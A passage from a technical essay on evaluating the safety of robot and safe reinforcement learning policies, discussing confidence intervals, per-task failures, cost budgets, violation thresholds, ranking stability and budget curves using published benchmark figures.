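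The bootstrap resamples only the costs observed in the test. This is a modest problem for the VSI, which can't exceed 1, but a serious one for summed costs. Suppose 1% of a policy's rollouts have a cost of 600 and the rest have a cost of 0. The true mean is 6, but 13% of 200-rollout tests would contain only zero-cost rollouts, and the bootstrap interval would then run from 0 to 0.

### Repeated rollouts of a few tasks

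These calculations treat rollouts as independent, but each of Fan and colleagues' tabletop results comes from 200 rollouts made up of 20 attempts at each of ten tasks. Attempts at the same task share objects, layout and instruction, so they tend to go wrong in the same way. In the extreme case, a deterministic policy started 20 times from the same state in a deterministic simulator would produce 20 identical rollouts, which count as only one observation.

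In one published evaluation, 78% of OpenVLA-7B's 200 rollouts were safe on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten tasks about picking up a bowl from different places. The Wilson interval, 71.8 to 83.2%, is a fair description of the policy's performance on those ten tasks. For estimating safety on other, similar tasks, there are only ten observations, one safety rate per task. These rates range from 35 to 100%, and a standard interval for their mean runs from about 64 to 92%, more than twice as wide as the Wilson interval. To get such an interval from the bootstrap, an evaluator would resample whole tasks instead of single rollouts.

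A shared starting state can also affect the results of several policies at once. Fan and colleagues found that 17 of 22,500 rollouts were already in violation at the first step. Twelve of these, each from a different policy, began from the same faulty starting state, in which the contact force exceeded 200 newtons before the robot acted. The effect was small, at most half a percentage point per policy in that suite, but twelve policies failing in the same scene could look like strong evidence that the scene is hard.

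### One dangerous task

Policy B's bad rollouts may be concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose a policy attempts ten tasks 20 times each. Its cost is 100 in half its attempts to take a dish off a hot stove, and always 0 on the other nine tasks. Over all 200 rollouts, its mean cost is 5, its CVaR for the worst 5% is 100 and its share above 25 is 5%, exactly as for B. Accidents look rare in the pooled figures, but anyone who asks this robot to take a dish off the stove has a 50% chance of seeing one.

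OpenVLA-7B had a safety rate of 35% when picking up a bowl next to a cookie box, and between 60 and 100% on the other nine tasks. The cookie-box task produced 13 of the policy's 44 unsafe rollouts. The policy completed this task in 95% of attempts, so a success score would make the task look like one of its strengths. With 20 attempts, the interval for the task's safety rate is wide, from 18 to 57%, and the lowest of ten measured rates will usually be below that task's true rate. But if every task had a true safety rate of 78%, there would be less than one chance in 1,000 of any task scoring as low as 35%.

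Averaging over whole suites can also hide a poor result on one of them. Across the four tabletop suites, π0-FAST and GR00T-N1.7 had almost the same average share of safe rollouts, 71.8% and 72.0%. But π0-FAST's share on its worst suite, the long tasks, was 42.5%, while GR00T-N1.7's lowest share on any suite was 59.0%.

A pooled average also depends on the mix of tests. On the tests Zhang and colleagues designed to be impossible, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, compared with 12.4 on the ordinary task of finding an object. If one test in ten were impossible, FLaRe's pooled average would rise to 18.3, while the safety-trained policy's would rise only from 1.85 to 1.89. The share of impossible tests therefore affects how much safer the safety-trained policy appears, even if neither policy changes.

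Publishing results for each task solves most of this, but a tail average isn't much use for a single task, because the worst 5% of 20 rollouts is one rollout. A violation rate with its Wilson interval is more informative. An evaluator can then run more rollouts on the tasks with the worst rates and estimate those rates from the new rollouts alone, so that bad luck that got a task selected doesn't also inflate its estimated rate.

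## How does the cost budget decide which policies count as safe?

After reducing a policy's rollouts to one cost, whether a mean or a tail average, an evaluator still has to decide how much cost is acceptable. Evaluators usually discard every policy whose cost is over this budget, then rank the rest by reward or success rate. In CRAX, for example, Tomilin and colleagues say an algorithm "wins" a task if it earns the highest reward among those with an episodic cost below 25.

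A policy gets no extra credit for keeping its cost further below the budget. In CRAX, PPO with an adjustable penalty stayed within the budget in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other algorithm, but won only two of them. P3O, which raises its penalty gradually, stayed within the budget in 17 of the 24 and won eight. Plain PPO, which ignores costs, also won two, because its cost happened to be under 25 on those tasks.

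### Five winners on one navigation task

Ji and colleagues tested nine algorithms on PointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals and should avoid hazard circles on the way. They report each cost divided by the limit of 25, so a reported cost of 1.00 is an actual cost of 25. The table gives the actual costs and adds the budgets at which each algorithm would rank first.

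| Algorithm | Reward (PPO = 1) | Episodic cost | Ranks first at budgets of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 0.46 | 18.25 | 18.25 to 20.5 |
| PCPO | 0.71 | 20.5 | 20.5 to 22.75 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 | 22.75 | 22.75 to 27.5 |
| RCPO | 0.53 | 24.75 | — |
| CPPO-PID | 0.31 | 26.25 | — |
| CPO | 0.78 | 27.5 | 27.5 to 48.25 |
| FOCOPS | 0.56 | 33.0 | — |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 37.5 | — |
| PPO | 1.00 | 48.25 | 48.25 and above |

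The best compliant algorithm is CUP at a budget of 20, TRPO-Lagrangian at 25 and CPO at 28. Every algorithm with a cost limit was trained at a limit of 25, so the table shows which finished policies would pass at other budgets, but not which algorithm would do best if trained for a budget of 20.

The gaps between these costs are small compared with the usual uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three training runs, the 95% interval on a final score extended about 40% of the mean in either direction, averaged over their tasks. An interval that wide around TRPO-Lagrangian's 22.75 would run from about 14 to 32 and include all three budgets.

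Whether a policy counts as safe also depends on the software used to train it. Ji and colleagues compared their version of PPO-Lagrangian with OpenAI's original code, which had a cost of 19.25 and a reward of 0.66 on this task. Their version fails at a budget of 25, while OpenAI's would pass at 20 and beat CUP.

### How far over budget?

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a cost of 26 like a cost of 260. Ray and colleagues measure the difference with a normalised violation:

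$$\bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{\max(\epsilon,\ J_c^{E} - d)}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}$$

Here $J_c$ is the policy's average episodic cost, $d$ is the budget and $J_c^{E}$ is the cost of plain PPO in the same environment. Any policy within the budget scores 0, and PPO scores 1 if it is over the budget. With the PointGoal1 figures and a budget of 25, CPO scores 2.5/23.25, or 0.11, and PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.54. With a budget of 20, CPO's score rises to 0.27.

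When Ray and colleagues average over environments, the zero in the numerator stops a low cost in one environment from offsetting an excess in another. The denominator is a weakness when PPO itself is within the budget, because it then shrinks to $\epsilon$, and a policy that exceeds the budget by a single unit scores a million.

### The same rule for a household robot

In Safety-Fetch, one of the Safety-CHORES tasks, a robot has to find an object in a home and pick it up. The safety-trained policy of Zhang and colleagues had both the highest success rate and the lowest cost, so it wins at any budget it meets. The table shows which of the other seven policies would win without it.

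| Budget | Winner | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14.0 | None passes | — | — |
| 14.0 to 18.2 | SPOC-DINOv2 | 14.0% | 13.97 |
| 18.2 to 26.6 | FLaRe-RS | 45.0% | 18.19 |
| 26.6 to 40.1 | SPOC-SigLip-L with ground-truth detection | 56.1% | 26.61 |
| 40.1 to 43.4 | SPOC-SigLip-S with ground-truth detection | 59.7% | 40.11 |
| 43.4 and above | FLaRe | 60.5% | 43.36 |

The SPOC policies differ in their vision models. FLaRe-RS is FLaRe trained with safety costs subtracted from the reward. FLaRe ranks first at a budget of 45, SPOC-SigLip-L with ground-truth detection at 30, FLaRe-RS at 20 and SPOC-DINOv2 at 15. None of them meets a budget of 10.

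Two of the winners receive correct object detections from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. If those two policies are excluded, FLaRe-RS wins at every budget from 18.2 to 43.4.

Zhang and colleagues give two costs for their own policy on this task, 8.084 in the main results and 8.984 in the table of tests with altered lighting, colours and materials. Their headline 83.58% reduction in cost matches the first figure, and the average cost increase they report for the altered tests matches the second, so it isn't obvious which is the misprint. With a budget of 10, the policy counts as safe on either figure, but with a budget of 8.5 it counts as safe only if the cost is 8.084.

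### The customary 25

Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25, which allows one violating step in 40 over their 1,000-step episodes. Ji and colleagues kept this budget, as did Tomilin and colleagues, which makes it easier to compare algorithms within a benchmark.

The budget means little in a different benchmark. In Safety-CHORES, all nine policies tested on finding an object and all eight tested on picking one up would pass, but only three of the eight tested on fetching would. FLaRe would count as safe at finding objects, although its cost was almost seven times that of the safety-trained policy.

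### A share of a baseline's cost

Zhang and colleagues set their budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached by the end of its training. They chose a relative budget to avoid an arbitrary absolute number, and it also adapts to the task. Based on FLaRe's test results, the budget would be about 2.5 for finding an object, 1.4 for picking one up and 8.7 for fetching one. The fetching budget lies between the two costs printed for the safety-trained policy, so the misprint could affect whether that policy passes.

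A relative budget loosens as the baseline gets worse. If FLaRe had hit twice as many things, the budget would have doubled, and a policy that failed might have passed without any change in its behaviour.

Whether a policy counts as safe also depends on the baseline used to set the budget. The navigation policy Poliformer had a cost of 9.2 for finding an object. A budget of 20% of that would be 1.84, and the safety-trained policy, at 1.854, would narrowly fail. If the baseline were SPOC-SigLip-S with ground-truth detection, the budget would be 4.7 and the same policy would pass easily.

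The budget is also highest where the baseline is most harmful. On the impossible tasks, 20% of FLaRe's average cost would be 14.3, and an imitation-trained SPOC policy, with a cost of 14.6, would nearly meet that budget. Meeting a relative budget therefore shows that a policy is much less harmful than a particular baseline, but not that it is safe enough for a home.

A violation threshold can also be relative. In CRAX's speed-limit tasks, Tomilin and colleagues set the limit at 100, 75 or 50% of the speed a robot reaches without one, so a faster baseline would give a higher limit.

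Zhang and colleagues also tried budgets of 10, 20 and 50% of FLaRe's cost at the end of training. That cost was 11.6 for finding an object, so the budgets were about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8. Stricter budgets led to lower costs, but the team warns that 10% might slightly reduce success, and calls 20% a balance. These results are good evidence that the training method responds to its budget, but a robot's owner can't learn from them whether 2.3 collisions per search are tolerable.

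### The case for zero

A budget of zero seems less arbitrary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *SafeRL-Kit* that a self-driving car should keep its cost as close to zero as possible because any violation could be catastrophic. However, they set limits between 0.02 and 0.1 in their training runs, probably because an estimate of future cost is almost never exactly zero.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive budgets for what they call soft constraints, such as battery use or wear, where some cost is tolerable if it is rare. But they argue that no collision is acceptable for a robot working near people. They also object that using a positive budget confuses the designer's requirement with a setting that someone tunes to make training work.

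When existing algorithms were trained with a cost limit of 15 instead of 0, their policies were much less safe on easier tasks and earned barely higher rewards. On harder tasks, the looser limit raised rewards modestly but made the policies clearly less safe.

A cost budget of zero rules out almost every policy. Wagner and colleagues compared their own algorithm with ten others, all aiming for zero cost, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Only one of the 77 average costs was zero, that of CPO on a task with a speed limit. On the harder version of the point robot's goal task, even the safest algorithm violated a constraint in 12% of episodes and earned a negative reward.

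Wagner and colleagues therefore report the share of episodes with no violation, along with a "safe reward" that counts the reward from any unsafe episode as 0. They highlight the best safe reward only among algorithms that avoid violations in at least half of episodes. That cut-off works like a budget, and moving it changes the winner on the same goal task:

| Minimum share of episodes without a violation | Winner | Safe reward | Share without a violation |
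|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | FOCOPS | 2.2 | 34% |
| 50% | SB-TRPO, their own algorithm | 1.6 | 68% |
| 70% | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% |

The same problem arises with VLA policies. Fan and colleagues found that no policy got through any task suite without breaking a rule in at least one rollout, and the highest share of safe rollouts was 98%. An evaluator who sets the budget at zero cost per rollout still has to decide how many rollouts may exceed it.

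The practical objection to a budget of zero is that some contact is unavoidable. In Fan and colleagues' drawer-to-counter task, every success broke a rule, so a budget of zero would reject any policy that ever completed the task.

Someone who favours a budget of zero can reply that necessary contact shouldn't count as a violation, so the evaluator should correct the rule for that task and not raise the budget. This is convincing for serious harm, such as striking a person, if the violation threshold marks the point where harm begins. It is less convincing for scuffs and nudges, where Ray and colleagues' argument about saturation applies better. An owner may see no useful difference between one nudged salt shaker a month and none. With separate budgets, an evaluator can set zero for serious harm and a positive limit for scuffs and nudges.

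### Moving the violation threshold

Changing the violation threshold can also change whether a policy counts as safe, even if the budget stays the same. Suppose the budget allows a kitchen robot to break a rule in at most 30% of rollouts. Across the nine kitchen policies of Fan and colleagues, the average share of unsafe rollouts was 74% with a force limit of 100 newtons, 51% with 200 and 23% with 500, so the average policy is within budget only with the 500-newton limit.

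Whether the ranking of policies changes is a separate question, because every policy could look safer without any of them changing places. Fan and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which they also used to compare success with safety:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For example, the rankings ABCD and ACBD contain six pairs. Five are in the same order and one, B and C, is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 0.8 means 90% of pairs keep their order. Fan and colleagues use a version called tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for ties.

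For each changed limit, the table compares the ranking of policies by share of safe rollouts with their ranking under the standard limits. Tau is an average over the five task suites.

| Changed limit | Standard limit | Tau | Suites where the safest policy stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, 100 N | 200 N | 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
| Force, 500 N | 200 N | 0.68 | 0 of 5 |
| Displacement, 10 mm | 5 mm | 0.83 | 5 of 5 |
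| Displacement, 50 mm | 5 mm | 0.66 | 4 of 5 |
| Tilt, 20° | 15° | 0.96 | 5 of 5 |
| Tilt, 30° | 15° | 0.87 | 4 of 5 |
| Torque, 176 N·m | 87 N·m | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that rankings are robust to moderate changes, which they define as all of these except the 50-millimetre limit. Across the six moderate changes and three safety scores (the share of safe rollouts, the share of unsafe successes and the severity index), the average tau was 0.84. The top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons.

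Those averages somewhat overstate how stable the rankings are. In 33 of the 90 comparisons, no policy's score changed because the altered limit made no difference to any rollout. Of these 33, 15 involved the torque limit. In the other 57 comparisons, the average tau was 0.75, and the top policy stayed the same in 39, or about two-thirds.

The force limit has the most effect on which policies count as safe. Relaxing it to 500 newtons changed which policy ranked safest in all five suites, although Fan and colleagues count a new tie for first place as a change. The original leads were also small. On one tabletop suite, VLA-Adapter ranked first by one safe rollout out of 200. The broad order of the policies is therefore more reliable than the first-place result.

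### Reading a budget curve

Instead of choosing one budget for every reader, an evaluator can publish the best success rate attainable at each budget. If policy $i$ has success rate $S_i$ and cost $C_i$, the curve is

$$S^*(d) = \max\{S_i : C_i \le d\}.$$

The best success rate within the budget rises in steps as the budget grows. The Safety-Fetch table above gives one example of these steps. At a budget of 20, the best success rate is 45%, from FLaRe-RS. The same policy is best at any budget from 18.2 to 26.6, so a reader who chooses 20 doesn't need to justify that exact number. But 20 is near the bottom of that range, and lowering the budget to 18 would reduce the best success rate to 14%.

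Adding the safety-trained policy makes the curve much simpler. No policy passes at a budget below 8, and the best success rate is 63.7% at every budget from 9 upwards. People who disagree about the right budget would still choose the same policy if their budgets were all at least 9, which is a stronger result than one policy being best at a single budget.

A steep step in the graph can also result from sampling error. On LIBERO's long tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-7B was unsafe in 20.5% of its 200 rollouts and succeeded in 41%, while VLA-Adapter was unsafe in 25.5% and succeeded in 94%. Raising the budget from 25% to 26% unsafe rollouts therefore raises the best success rate from 41% to 94%. VLA-Adapter exceeded the 25% budget by one rollout, and the 95% Wilson interval for its unsafe rate runs from about 20% to 32%. The graph should show such an interval for each policy's cost, and a reader should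 treat a policy's safety as undecided if its interval includes the budget.

The curve can also show when the winning policy is weak. SPOC-DINOv2 wins Safety-Fetch at a budget of 15 with a success rate of only 14%. If FLaRe-RS stood still in about 18% of its rollouts, chosen at random, and incurred no cost in them, its average cost would fall from 18.2 to 15 and it would still succeed in 37% of rollouts. On the graph, SPOC-DINOv2 lies well below the straight line from the origin to FLaRe-RS. Budgets on average cost are flawed in this respect, because FLaRe-RS would meet the budget without moving any more safely in the remaining rollouts.

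A curve built from finished policies helps someone choose among them, but comparing training methods requires a new training run at each budget, because a method may behave differently when it aims for a stricter limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to the budget on every task, but tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it to 35 gained. A designer who saw only the result at 25 wouldn't know how much reward a stricter budget would lose.

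Evaluators should vary the violation threshold as well as the budget. With step-by-step force records, they can draw one curve for a limit of 200 newtons and another for 500 without running the robot again. If the same policy is best on both curves at the budgets a buyer would consider, the buyer can choose it without setting an exact budget or force limit. If the best policy differs between the curves, the buyer has to decide how much contact force is acceptable before choosing one.
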